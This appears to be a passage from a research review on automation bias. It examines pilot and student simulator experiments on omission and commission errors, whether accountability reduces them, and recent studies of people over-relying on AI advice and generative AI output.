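The pilots all flew glass-cockpit aircraft, in which electronic displays and flight management computers replace most of the separate dials. Checking takes more work in such a cockpit than it did in the students' task, where the gauges and the map were always on the screen. Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) describes displays that look simple but contain layers of data, whose meaning depends on the system's mode. She gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they were using, the same setting commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. To catch a mistake like that, a pilot has to know which readings should agree and compare them.

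Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The magazine does not name the experiment, but its description fits this one. A later experiment with two-person crews also included a false engine fire, so some of the magazine's details may come from that experiment.

The scenarios gave pilots opportunities for both omission and commission errors. The pilots probably flew alone, because Skitka cites the experiment among earlier work on automation bias and says that virtually all of that work tested one person working alone. On a real airliner, a colleague might have caught some of the errors or questioned a decision, so the results describe individual pilots better than they describe airline crews.

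### The false engine fire

The researchers programmed the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine data and warnings, to give a false warning of an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had heard a reminder that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire after the flight, they said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

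Shutting down the healthy engine was a commission error by the pilots' own standard. When they had time to think about it, they rejected shutting down an engine just as a precaution, even though an airliner can fly with one engine shut down and a fire that the crew ignores may destroy the plane. Ignorance doesn't explain the error either, since they knew which other cues to look for.

Urgency may explain part of it, since a fire warning itself creates time pressure. Mosier reports a later experiment in which pilots who encountered conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis and double-checked more, but under time pressure they searched significantly less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate. Aviation Today also suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the equipment.

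The flights had no comparison group without the automated warning, so they can't show how many pilots would have shut down the engine on other evidence. The older comparison, in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic equipment shut down an engine against 25 per cent with paper checklists, comes closer to showing this. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) attributes the same figures to a 1992 simulation by Mosier and others, in which the checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. The figures suggest that automation made the mistake much more common, although the 1992 pilots had to choose between engines and the later ones had to decide whether there was a fire at all.

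The engine shutdowns also limit what the experiment could show about accountability, because nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, whether or not they had received the accountability instruction and whether or not they felt accountable. The difference in errors between pilots who felt accountable and those who did not must therefore have come mainly from other events, most likely the failures that the automation did not announce.

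### Why the instruction may have made no difference

The most natural explanation is that pilots already feel accountable. They hold licences, take regular proficiency checks and know that investigators will examine any accident, so a researcher's instruction adds little. But not every pilot in the study felt accountable, since the post hoc analysis compared those who reported feeling accountable with others who did not. On this explanation, the instruction could have influenced only the pilots who did not already feel accountable.

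The imposed accountability may also have been too weak to influence the pilots. An airline pilot in a research simulator has no job or licence at stake, and may not regard a psychologist as someone who can judge his or her flying. The students, by contrast, answered to an experimenter who had just taught them the task. Mosier describes the pilots' sense of accountability as "internalized", and one briefing may not do much to change a feeling acquired over a career.

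A manipulation check would help separate these explanations from a failure of accountability itself. If the instruction made many more pilots feel accountable and they still made as many errors, the result would count against accountability as a remedy.

The sample may also have been too small. Airline pilots are harder to recruit than undergraduates who need course credit, so each group probably had at most 40 pilots, the group size in the 80-student experiment. The table gives the smallest effect that an experiment with two equal groups would detect four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level. For groups of size *n*, this is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations, or slightly more when the groups are small. These figures were calculated for this report and are not results from the experiment.

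| Pilots in each group | Smallest detectable difference in average errors (standard deviations) | If half the uninstructed pilots miss an event, miss rate needed among instructed pilots |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.32 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 11% |
| 40 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 26% |

Even with 40 pilots in each group, the experiment would have reliably detected an effect only if the instruction cut misses on a typical event by more than half. For comparison, teaching students about omission and commission errors lowered their commission errors by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in Skitka's experiment with pairs. If accountability had helped pilots that much, the difference would have been statistically significant about 64 per cent of the time with 20 pilots in each group and about 35 per cent with ten.

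The null result therefore rules out a very large benefit from the instruction, but not a smaller one that would still be useful. It also does not show that pilots respond to accountability differently from students. That would require comparing the two samples' effect sizes directly, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the true effects are the same.

### How the researchers identified pilots who felt accountable

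The pilots reported how accountable they had felt, probably in the questionnaire they completed after flying. Mosier writes of pilots who reported a "higher" sense of accountability, which suggests that they answered on a scale and that the researchers compared high scorers with low scorers.

Post hoc comparisons of this kind are more likely to produce a significant result by chance, because researchers can choose which question to use, where to divide the scale and which errors to count. If there is no real effect and they make five independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. With ten comparisons it is 40 per cent. Answers to similar questions tend to agree, so the true risk would be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

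Descriptions of the result vary. The 1996 abstracts by Mosier and colleagues and by Burdick and colleagues differ on what people felt accountable for, and the 1998 article mentions both performance and strategies. These descriptions may summarize the same questions differently, or they may report results from different questions. Chance alone is less likely to explain the result because the pilots who felt accountable differed from the others in both checking and errors, and Mosier and colleagues reported the same pattern among students.

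### Felt accountability and random assignment

Burdick and colleagues call accountability a "debiasing" intervention, but the benefit they report is for participants who felt accountable. Neither 1996 abstract mentions that the instruction had no significant effect on pilots, so someone reading only the abstracts could easily conclude that experimenters reduced pilots' errors by making them accountable.

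An invented example shows how felt accountability could be correlated with fewer errors without preventing any. Suppose 40 pilots each face four unannounced failures. Twenty are careful and miss one failure each, and the other 20 miss three each. Sixteen of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, but only six of the others do. The 22 pilots who feel accountable then average about 1.5 misses and the remaining 18 about 2.6, although the feeling has had no effect on anyone's flying.

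If the experimenters had instead divided the same 40 pilots by coin toss, each group would have had about ten careful pilots and averaged about two misses. Random assignment spreads carefulness and other unmeasured qualities roughly evenly, so a later difference between the groups is good evidence that the instruction had an effect. When pilots sort themselves by how they felt, the groups may also differ in those other qualities.

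### Whether feeling accountable made pilots check

Mosier nevertheless interprets the result causally. She writes that it suggests accountability is one factor that encourages pilots to reason more analytically, which in a cockpit means comparing indicators and looking for inconsistencies. This is plausible, because pilots who expect to answer for how they used the automation have a reason to check it, and those who check will catch more failures. The student experiment also supports her interpretation, because the experimenters assigned accountability in that study and errors fell.

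Carefulness could also produce the same correlation. A conscientious pilot may both check instruments out of habit and feel answerable for the flight. Skitka told Aviation Today that some people may be innately more vigilant than others and that researchers should look into it. If carefulness is the whole explanation, making a careless pilot feel accountable would not lead them to check instruments more.

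Performance could also have affected how accountable the pilots felt. If they answered the accountability questions after the flight, those who had caught several failures would have known that their checking had mattered, and could reasonably have concluded that they had taken responsibility for the outcome. Pilots who had missed the same failures would often not have known it, so they would have had less reason to think about responsibility. Asking the questions before the flight would remove this possibility, though it would not rule out differences in carefulness as an explanation.

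The instruction's lack of effect fits the carefulness explanation well, because an instruction cannot change how careful a pilot is by nature. But it does not refute Mosier's interpretation, because the instruction could only reduce errors among pilots whom it made feel more accountable. If 60 per cent of pilots felt accountable without the instruction and 80 per cent with it, and feeling accountable lowered errors by a full standard deviation, the instruction would lower the group's average by only 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers would have needed about 390 pilots in each group to detect that reliably.

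Felt accountability could therefore be a strong cause of checking even though the experiment found no effect of imposing it, but the pilot data give no particular reason to prefer this explanation to a difference in carefulness. The main evidence that accountability changes behaviour comes from the students. The correlation among pilots is a reason to run another experiment with a stronger instruction, but not a reason for airlines to expect fewer errors if they issue such an instruction.

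### Pilots' false memories of a fire

Many of the pilots' explanations for shutting down the engine relied on cues that had never appeared. Mosier reports that pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire. She calls this phantom memory and says it also occurred in the later experiment with crews.

She takes it as an example of people seeing what they expect to see. Most real fire warnings come with other signs, so a pilot who believes the EICAS message expects those signs and may fill in any that are missing. On this account, experience makes the problem worse because it strengthens the expectation.

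The false memories may also have formed after the decision. The pilots had shut down an engine even though they believed that an EICAS message alone did not justify doing so. Remembering a second cue would make their action consistent with that belief. The reminder before the flight had told them which cues a real fire would produce, so they already knew what a second cue could be. Asking pilots afterwards cannot show whether they misperceived the displays or misremembered them. The researchers could have tested this by pausing the simulator just after the message appeared and asking what was on the displays.

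In either case, pilots' accounts are poor evidence of what they actually checked. The link between felt accountability and verification is fairly secure if the researchers recorded checking from the pilots' actions in the simulator. But if they relied even partly on pilots' recollections, those who felt accountable may have remembered more checking, perhaps because they thought a responsible pilot would have done it. The link with errors is safer, since the simulator can record whether a pilot corrected a failure.

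Simulator records can show that a pilot is wrong about whether a warning light was on, but there is no separate record of how accountable the pilot felt. Phantom memory shows that pilots could sincerely reconstruct the story of a flight to fit its outcome. This makes it more plausible that some of them inferred how accountable they had felt from how well the flight had gone, though it does not show that they misreported their feelings.

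The same problem affects research outside the simulator. Mosier cites her and Jacobson's 2004 analysis of pilots' incident reports, in which pilots dealing with equipment problems tended to describe checking and cross-checking indicators. They may have remembered some checks that they never made.

It also makes it hard to apply the useful distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a system without consulting the contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with excessive deference. A pilot who shuts down an engine and remembers a confirming light that never came on could have shown either form. He may not have looked, or he may have looked at an unlit indicator and not taken it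 in. His own account would fit neither form, because he believes he checked and the evidence supported him.

### Experience and omission errors

Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 article's finding that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. They use it to caution against generalising from radiology, where inexperienced readers followed wrong advice more often. This surprising result calls for the same caution as the link with felt accountability, because experience could not be randomly assigned. Pilots with more hours also tend to be older and to have learned on older aircraft, and either could affect how they monitor a glass cockpit. All of the pilots were professionals, so "inexperienced" is relative here.

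Mosier agrees that experience can work against a pilot in an electronic cockpit, but her example, phantom memory, is weak support for the claim. The false memories show that professional pilots can see or remember what they expect. To show that experience causes this, she would have to report that pilots with more hours had more false memories.

Her broader argument gives a better reason to expect the result. Experienced pilots learn to recognise situations quickly from familiar patterns, which works well for judging a landing through the window but less well for noticing that two numbers on a display don't match. In *Myths of 'Naturalistic' Decision Making in Aviation*, Mosier lists the belief that expert intuition is sufficient in modern cockpits as one of the myths that persist in aviation research. Pilots may also learn from long experience with reliable automation that they seldom gain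 anything by checking it.

The radiology result is less contradictory than it appears. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Experience helped considerably, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong.

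Those were commission errors. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and had to decide whether to accept a suggestion, so knowing what a tumour looks like helped them directly. To avoid an omission error, a pilot has to look at a display without being prompted, and expertise in reading the display doesn't help a pilot who never looks at it. Experience could therefore protect people from bad advice and still leave them as likely as novices, or more likely, to miss an unannounced failure.

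If the finding about omission errors is right, differences in experience could explain the lower error rate among pilots who felt accountable only if less experienced pilots were more likely to feel that way. Senior pilots might be expected to feel more accountable, since captains have final authority over a flight. If they did, and also missed more unannounced failures, their seniority would have raised the error rate among pilots who felt accountable.

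## How expecting to justify oneself could reduce errors

If accountability reduces errors, as the student experiment suggests, it must change how people use the aid and the instruments. People who expect to justify themselves could watch the instruments more closely, check the aid's directives more often, or give more weight to a reading that contradicts the aid. Each change would prevent different errors, so a training programme that encouraged the wrong one might achieve little.

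### Vigilance, verification and discounting

In W/PANES, a more vigilant student would keep glancing at the gauges and the map even when the screen showed no message. That is the only dependable way to catch an event the aid does not signal, so vigilance mainly reduces omission errors. It can also prevent some commission errors, because a student who has just seen every pointer in the normal range has reason to doubt a message to press reset.

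To verify a directive, the student checks it against the gauge or map and presses the button only if the two agree. This reduces commission errors but does not help with unannounced events, because they come with no directive to check.

Expecting to justify a choice could also make people less likely to discount a gauge reading that contradicts the automated aid, but it would not help a student who never looked at the gauge.

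A count of commission errors can't show whether people checked more or discounted less. Suppose a student checks a proportion *c* of the wrong directives and follows all the others. If the student also follows a proportion *d* of the directives he or she has checked, the commission error rate is

*e* = (1 − *c*) + *cd*.

The usual error rate of 65 per cent would result if students checked 35 per cent of wrong directives and always believed the instruments, or if they checked 60 per cent and still followed the aid after 42 per cent of those checks. A fall to 50 per cent is just as ambiguous. Students could have checked 50 per cent of the directives instead of 35 per cent, or checked 60 per cent as before and followed the aid after only 17 per cent of those checks.

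To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know when people looked at the instruments and what they did next.

| Change in behaviour | Errors it could reduce | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| More vigilance | Mainly omission | More looks at the instruments when there is no message |
| More verification | Commission | More looks between a directive and the response |
| Less discounting | Commission | As many looks, but fewer wrong directives followed after them |

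The evidence from the accountability experiments is strongest for verification. Mosier and colleagues found that students and pilots who felt accountable verified more often, but the researchers had not randomly assigned that feeling.

If Wilkins is right that accountability also reduced students' omission errors, more verification cannot fully explain its effect. Those students must have looked at the instruments more often without a prompt, or at least paid more attention when they looked.

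### Two accounts of commission errors

In their 2000 article on the student experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commission errors to a combination of failing to take information into account and believing that automated aids have superior judgment.

Failing to take information into account could mean never looking at a gauge, or looking and not using what it showed. The belief that an automated aid has superior judgment most naturally suggests the second, since a person who sees two sources disagree will side with the one they think is better. It could also discourage people from looking at all, because they would see little point in checking an aid they already think is better.

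Skitka took a firmer position in her NASA report, arguing that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources before acting, which she called "short-circuited analysis". On this view, commission and omission errors are both mainly failures of vigilance, and people do not trust a gauge reading less because a computer disagrees with it. Her evidence came from three studies in which students read about an emergency instead of flying through one.

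### The scenario studies

Students in W/PANES had to look for information that contradicted the aid, whereas Skitka's scenarios gave it to them. If people discount gauges in favour of automation, they should prefer the computer even after reading what both sources recommend. If they show no such preference, the commission errors in W/PANES are more likely to have come from not checking the gauges.

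In the aeroplane scenario, 70 students imagined they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang, smelled smoke and found the plane hard to handle. The flight management computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The experimenters first made sure each student understood what the two sources recommended.

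The students then made 18 choices between the engines. Skitka varied whether the nearest airport was close or far, and the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, each of which had three levels. The two lower levels were 50 and 80 per cent. Her report gives the highest as 90 per cent in some places and 99 per cent in others.

She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students followed the computer about 50.5 per cent of the time. They responded strongly to the reliability figures, but the distance to the airport made no difference.

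The individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33 instead of zero. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer automation and others prefer gauges, but many students may have used a favourite source only to break ties, without overruling a more reliable one. One source was more reliable in 12 of the 18 choices, six times the computer and six times the gauges, so a student who always followed the better source would score zero across those 12. The other six choices were ties. A student who also chose the computer in every tie would average 6/18, or 0.33, and one who chose the gauges in every tie would average −0.33.

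Another 69 students imagined driving home late at night in a car with an on-board computer. For half of them, the computer warned that the engine was overheating because it had no oil pressure, while the gauges showed normal readings. For the other half, the gauges showed the fault and the computer reported nothing wrong, even when the driver asked it to check again. The students chose whether to stop or keep driving.

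In the last scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor that might be overheating because its coolant had stopped flowing. Again, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown for half of them and the gauges indicated one for the rest. Skitka dropped the 50 per cent reliability level here because reliability had consistently affected choices in the other two scenarios.

The table gives the average preferences, with approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from Skitka's averages and standard deviations.

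| Scenario | Students | Average preference (−1 = gauges, +1 = computer) | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aeroplane | 70 | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.20 |

None of the averages differs significantly from zero. The aeroplane result rules out more than a slight overall preference for the computer. The nuclear result is less precise and is compatible with students following the computer up to 60 per cent of the time.

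### The preference for action

In the flight task, the AMA's directives were always to press something, while the instrument readings usually meant that students should press nothing or a different button. Students might also have followed wrong directives because they preferred doing something to doing nothing, whatever they thought of the aid. Skitka therefore varied which source called for action.

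Students in the car and nuclear scenarios did show such a preference. In the nuclear scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, meaning that students shut down the reactor in roughly 68 per cent of choices in the first case and 69 per cent in the second. Positive and negative scores like these cancel out in the overall average, so it can be close to zero even though the students had a clear preference.

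The preference also depended on what could go wrong. In the car scenario, students leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood, but not in one they knew to be unsafe. In the nuclear scenario, they favoured a shutdown even when overheating posed no threat to health, and more strongly when it could release radioactivity. Some students were willing to act on the less reliable source.

A wrong directive in W/PANES resembled the car warning in a safe neighbourhood, because an unnecessary button press did no obvious harm. The preference for action may therefore have contributed to the commission errors, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. In the car scenario, this preference disappeared when the computer was right only half the time and the gauges had the highest reliability. Students then followed the gauges whether they indicated stopping or driving on. The flight students had been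 told that their gauges were always right, so the preference should have had little effect if they had checked them.

Comparing two kinds of wrong directive would directly test whether a preference for action led students to follow the aid. Some directives named the wrong button for an event that had occurred. The student had to press a button anyway, so a preference for action could not explain choosing the one the aid named. Other directives told students to respond to events that had not happened. If students followed both kinds equally often, the preference for action would have added little.

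Accountability might even strengthen this preference, because shutting down a healthy reactor is probably easier to justify than leaving an overheating one running. An operator who expects questions might therefore act on a doubtful warning more readily, although Skitka did not test this.

### What the scenarios leave undecided

Skitka said the most encouraging news from her studies was that people did not dismiss gauge readings when a computer disagreed. If they did, she thought, a remedy would be very difficult or even impossible to find. If they just failed to look at the gauges, training could help, as could displays that made the gauges as noticeable as the computer's messages.

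The scenarios show that students can weigh a computer against gauges fairly when they have read both and have time to think. That result and the flight students' low estimates of the aid's reliability are both good evidence that students don't generally believe computers know best.

It is harder to tell how the flight students made their errors. Each scenario question gave a percentage for each source, and the percentages kept changing while the story stayed the same. Anyone answering 18 such questions would soon see that the numbers were supposed to matter. The students also had no joystick to control, no ten-second limit, and no experience of the computer being right dozens of times in a row. Under those conditions, people might discount gauges that they would take into account on paper.

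Checking that the students had understood both recommendations made the comparison fair, but it also ensured that everyone had noticed the disagreement. Someone flying the task could look at a gauge, expect it to agree with the message, and fail to notice that it didn't. The scenarios could not reveal this kind of error, which is neither a failure to look nor a decision to trust the aid over the gauge. A lack of discounting in the scenarios therefore does not prove that the flight students had failed to look.

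### Checking without noticing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports experiments that recorded what people checked. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something went wrong, an aid gave three-quarters of them a diagnosis, and the rest had to find the fault themselves. The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis were hidden until the student clicked on them, and each stayed visible for ten seconds.

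The aid was right until late in the session, when it gave a false diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted that diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. W/PANES had no such baseline for commission errors.

Only seven of the 18 had skipped any of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, including those that contradicted the aid. If the proportions were the same in W/PANES, more checking alone would prevent fewer than half of the commission errors.

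The time students spent on each reading helps explain how they could check everything and still be wrong. Those who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, apparently because they had noticed a conflict and were trying to resolve it. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of them had kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to the readings.

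Reading times cannot completely rule out discounting, since a person may notice a conflict and dismiss it at once. So in a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues asked participants who had just accepted a false diagnosis what they had checked and what the readings had been. They concluded that commission errors can result from incomplete checking, active discounting or inattentive checking. Their account is more complicated than Skitka's, and it is based on people using an aid instead of imagining one.

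The proportions may not carry over to W/PANES. Manzey's students had been trained to cross-check and opened about 93 per cent of the necessary readings, while Skitka's usual instructions made checking optional, so her students probably failed to look more often. Participants also failed to look more often in earlier experiments with the life-support task, in which between 21 and 75 per cent followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who followed it had not checked it fully.

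Accountability can fail to prevent inattentive checking if operators expect to be asked only whether they checked, because they can open every reading without taking it in and still answer yes. They have to take the readings in if they expect to explain what the readings showed. An experiment using a task like Manzey's could randomly assign participants to one of these two expectations. If both groups made the same number of checks, but those expecting to explain the readings spent longer on contradictory ones and made fewer errors, accountability would have improved their attention.

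### Handing responsibility to the aid

Accountability might also work by making people less willing to leave the job to the computer. Aided students who said in Skitka's questionnaire that the AMA had let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 39 students. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.14 to 0.66 for omission errors and from 0.43 to 0.81 for commission errors. The intervals overlap enough that handing over responsibility may be equally related to both.

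Skitka found a similar pattern for the belief that the AMA had helped students respond more accurately, which correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.59 with commission errors. That belief was largely correct, since aided students gave more correct responses overall. Students could hold it while knowing the gauges were more accurate than the AMA, because nobody could watch every gauge and the joystick at once.

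Her table shows that students who thought the AMA had given more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). She thought the results contradictory because she read the table the opposite way, as showing that students who considered the AMA most reliable made the fewest errors. Read correctly, the results are consistent, since the students who relied on the AMA and thought well of it made more errors.

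These correlations do not establish causes, because the students answered after the task. For example, a student who checked more directives would have discovered more wrong ones and rated the AMA as less reliable.

Boredom could also explain why students who handed over responsibility made more errors. A student who didn't care about the task might leave it to the AMA, make more errors, and agree that the AMA had taken responsibility. Overload is a less likely explanation, at least for commission errors, since students who made more of them tended to find the task less difficult. They may have found it easier because they were letting the AMA do much of it.

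Effort was not significantly related to either type of error. Accountability could still reduce errors by making people try harder, because Skitka measured effort by asking students whether they had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster. Responding faster leaves less time to check, so a student who reacted to accountability by hurrying could easily make more commission errors.

To show that accountability reduces errors by making people keep responsibility for the task, experimenters would have to assign accountability randomly and ask participants about responsibility before the aid started to fail. If this explanation is right, accountable students should be less inclined to hand the task over to the aid, and errors should fall mainly among those whose attitude changed.

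### Company, reminders and training

In her experiment with single students and pairs, Skitka tried three other ways of getting people to check: having a partner, reminders and training.

Crews missed an average of 31 per cent of unannounced events, so a second person should have helped a good deal. If two people each missed that many and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, and a pair would average 0.57 omission errors out of six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference that large. Skitka found no significant difference, so the pairs probably did not get the full benefit of two independent monitors.

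The arithmetic may have distracted the co-pilots, and each student may have relied on the AMA or the other student to notice events. Only the pilot could respond, so a co-pilot could prevent a commission error only by noticing the conflict and speaking up before the pilot pressed the button.

The word "Verify" beside each directive had no significant effect either. It appeared with both correct and wrong directives, so it did not indicate when the AMA had failed, and students could soon have learned to ignore it. It was also absent when the AMA failed to announce an event. The expectation of having to explain oneself persists between messages, so accountability may be better at preventing omission errors.

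Ordering crews to check the automation made no significant difference. Also explaining omission and commission errors to them reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the usual training.

The explanation may have persuaded students that checking was worth the effort. It could also have made them trust the gauges more when they did check, because the experimenters warned them that people follow an aid even when the instruments contradict it.

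Accounts of the experiment differ on which errors the training reduced. An abstract for a 1998 conference presentation reports fewer omission errors. Skitka's NASA report, which includes the averages for each type of training, reports fewer commission errors and no significant effect on omission errors. The published article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same result as the NASA report, so the conference abstract is probably mistaken. The difference matters because fewer omission errors would have meant that a short explanation could improve vigilance, which none of Skitka's interventions did.

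The training reduced only commission errors, which makes sense if it worked by getting students to check the automation. Even a student who has learned about omission errors has to keep remembering to look, with nothing on the screen as a reminder.

At about the same time, researchers at NASA Ames ran a parallel experiment with pairs of professional pilots in a part-task simulator called the mini-ACFS. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem for these crews too. The experiment shows that two professionals can make these errors together, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not measure how many errors the second pilot prevented.

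Despite both results, a colleague could still be a useful source of accountability. If a pilot had to tell the co-pilot which instrument confirmed a directive before acting on it, the pilot would have to look at the instrument and take in the reading, and the co-pilot could catch a mistake in time.

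## Whether later experiments found the same effect

To repeat the student result, an experimenter has to randomly assign some participants to expect to justify their performance, give everyone an aid that is sometimes wrong, and count omission and commission errors separately. Participants also need access to evidence that contradicts the aid, a condition that Jovchevski and colleagues include in their definition of automation bias.

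No later experiment appears to have met all of these conditions, and the two closest experiments on commission errors had conflicting results. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, found that people with little accountability for monitoring AI output made more of these errors. In a 2023 experiment on personnel selection, people who expected questions about their reasoning did not check significantly more than others or choose better applicants. Later experiments rarely study omission errors because most newer aids give a recommendation in every case.

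### Accountability for checking AI output

Le and Kunz ran six experiments on generative AI, which can produce fluent text containing plausible but false statements. The experiments had 1,370 participants, and one was conducted with 160 service employees from several industries. Participants with low accountability for monitoring the output were more likely to confirm something false. This is a commission error in the same sense as in the student task, provided that participants could have discovered that the output was wrong.

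These samples are much larger than those of the 1990s. An experiment that split 228 people, the average sample here, into two equal groups could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for two groups of 40.

Le and Kunz attribute the result to complacency, which they define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. An experiment that varies accountability can show that accountability affects complacency and errors, but it is harder to show that complacency causes the errors. For example, accountability could also make people more interested in the task, which could reduce both. The definition also leaves out people who check the output without taking in what they see, as many of Manzey's students did.

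Le and Kunz call the lack of accountability the "primary driver" of complacency. Their results support calling it a cause, but ranking it first would require comparing it with others, such as trust in the AI or boredom. They also found that low accountability was more harmful when tasks were complex and workloads were heavy. If the same is true of monitoring, accountability should matter most for operators who are busy with something else, as the students in W/PANES were with the joystick.

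Accountability for the outcome also helped by weakening the link between complacency and the tendency to make commission errors. This is consistent with the results of the overall-performance condition in the student experiment.

A difference between low-accountability and high-accountability groups does not show which condition changed people's behaviour. Telling employees that checking is someone else's job could make them careless, even if reminding them that it is their own job would have little effect. The pilots' results would fit this pattern, since most professionals probably start with some sense of accountability. If so, an organisation would gain more by not weakening that sense than by adding a reminder. Testing this would require a third group that received no message about accountability.

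### Rewards and pressure

Several other recent experiments changed what people stood to gain or lose, without asking them to justify anything. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested how people who could decline to answer used AI advice that was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated their willingness to decline. With no reward for accuracy, participants with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so they must have given up some correct answers for wrong ones.

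When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought the advice less, overrode it more often and answered more accurately, but the advice still had a large effect. The researchers compare this with the 2000 student experiment. The comparison is limited because paying people is different from holding them accountable, and the researchers did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere. Participants could also improve just by ignoring the advice, since it was usually wrong. The AMA in the student experiment was mostly correct, so a student who ignored it would have lost useful help.

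*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that pressure from higher stakes made people's reliance on AI advice more appropriate in some conditions and less appropriate in others. Accountability also creates pressure, so its effects could be similarly mixed.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies badly aligned incentives as a source of overreliance and suggests that accountability at work may influence how people use AI. Its experiment varied the incentives but not whether people had to justify their decisions. Spatola's *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both, and did not test accountability either.

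### Experiments still under way

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered two experiments of about 400 people each, due to finish in December 2027. Participants forecast product demand, most of them with an AI tool. The experimenters tell some participants that they are responsible for the tool's errors and tell others that an outside analytics team is. They separately vary what participants learn about the tool's development, training data and reliability.

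The main measure is the weight a person gives the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast).

Someone who first forecasts sales of 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. Following the advice raises the error from about 5 per cent to 24 per cent if actual sales are 105, but greatly reduces it if they are 135. A lower average weight would therefore not by itself mean less automation bias. The experimenters also plan to measure forecast accuracy, and they could come closer to measuring commission errors by analysing the forecasts that the AI made worse.

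Participants who hear that the outside team is responsible for monitoring and correcting the AI also have reason to think its forecasts are better. If they rely on the tool more, they may be responding to that information rather than to their own lack of accountability.

In the second experiment, Dharanikota and Ilango plan to separate who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. This should help distinguish the effect of being evaluated from that of being blamed, although none of the three requires users to explain their reasoning. The registry lists 10 January 2026 as the start of the intervention and 30 March as the date of registration. Readers will need to know whether the experimenters collected data between those dates, because a plan protects less against selective analysis if they had already seen some of the results.

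Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describe an experiment that randomly assigns people to accountability before they make a decision. It concerns selective adherence, which means accepting an algorithm's advice when it matches one's stereotypes. Their conference abstract gives no results. A positive result would not by itself show that accountability reduces automation bias, because people could stop favouring advice that matches their stereotypes and still follow just as much wrong advice.

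### A null result in personnel selection

*Check the box!*, a 2023 paper by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues, reports a closer test of the student result. The 93 participants, nine-tenths of them full-time students, imagined working in human resources. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them all. The researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrate one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by going beyond the opening screen.

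The "responsibility" condition in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment also included accountability. The researchers told participants in this group that the GDPR, the European data-protection law, required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They told a second group that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential, and gave a control group only basic information.

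| Measure | Control | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked because errors might occur (agreement, 1–5) | 3.00 | 4.03 | 3.00 |
| Checked because they felt responsible under the GDPR (agreement, 1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
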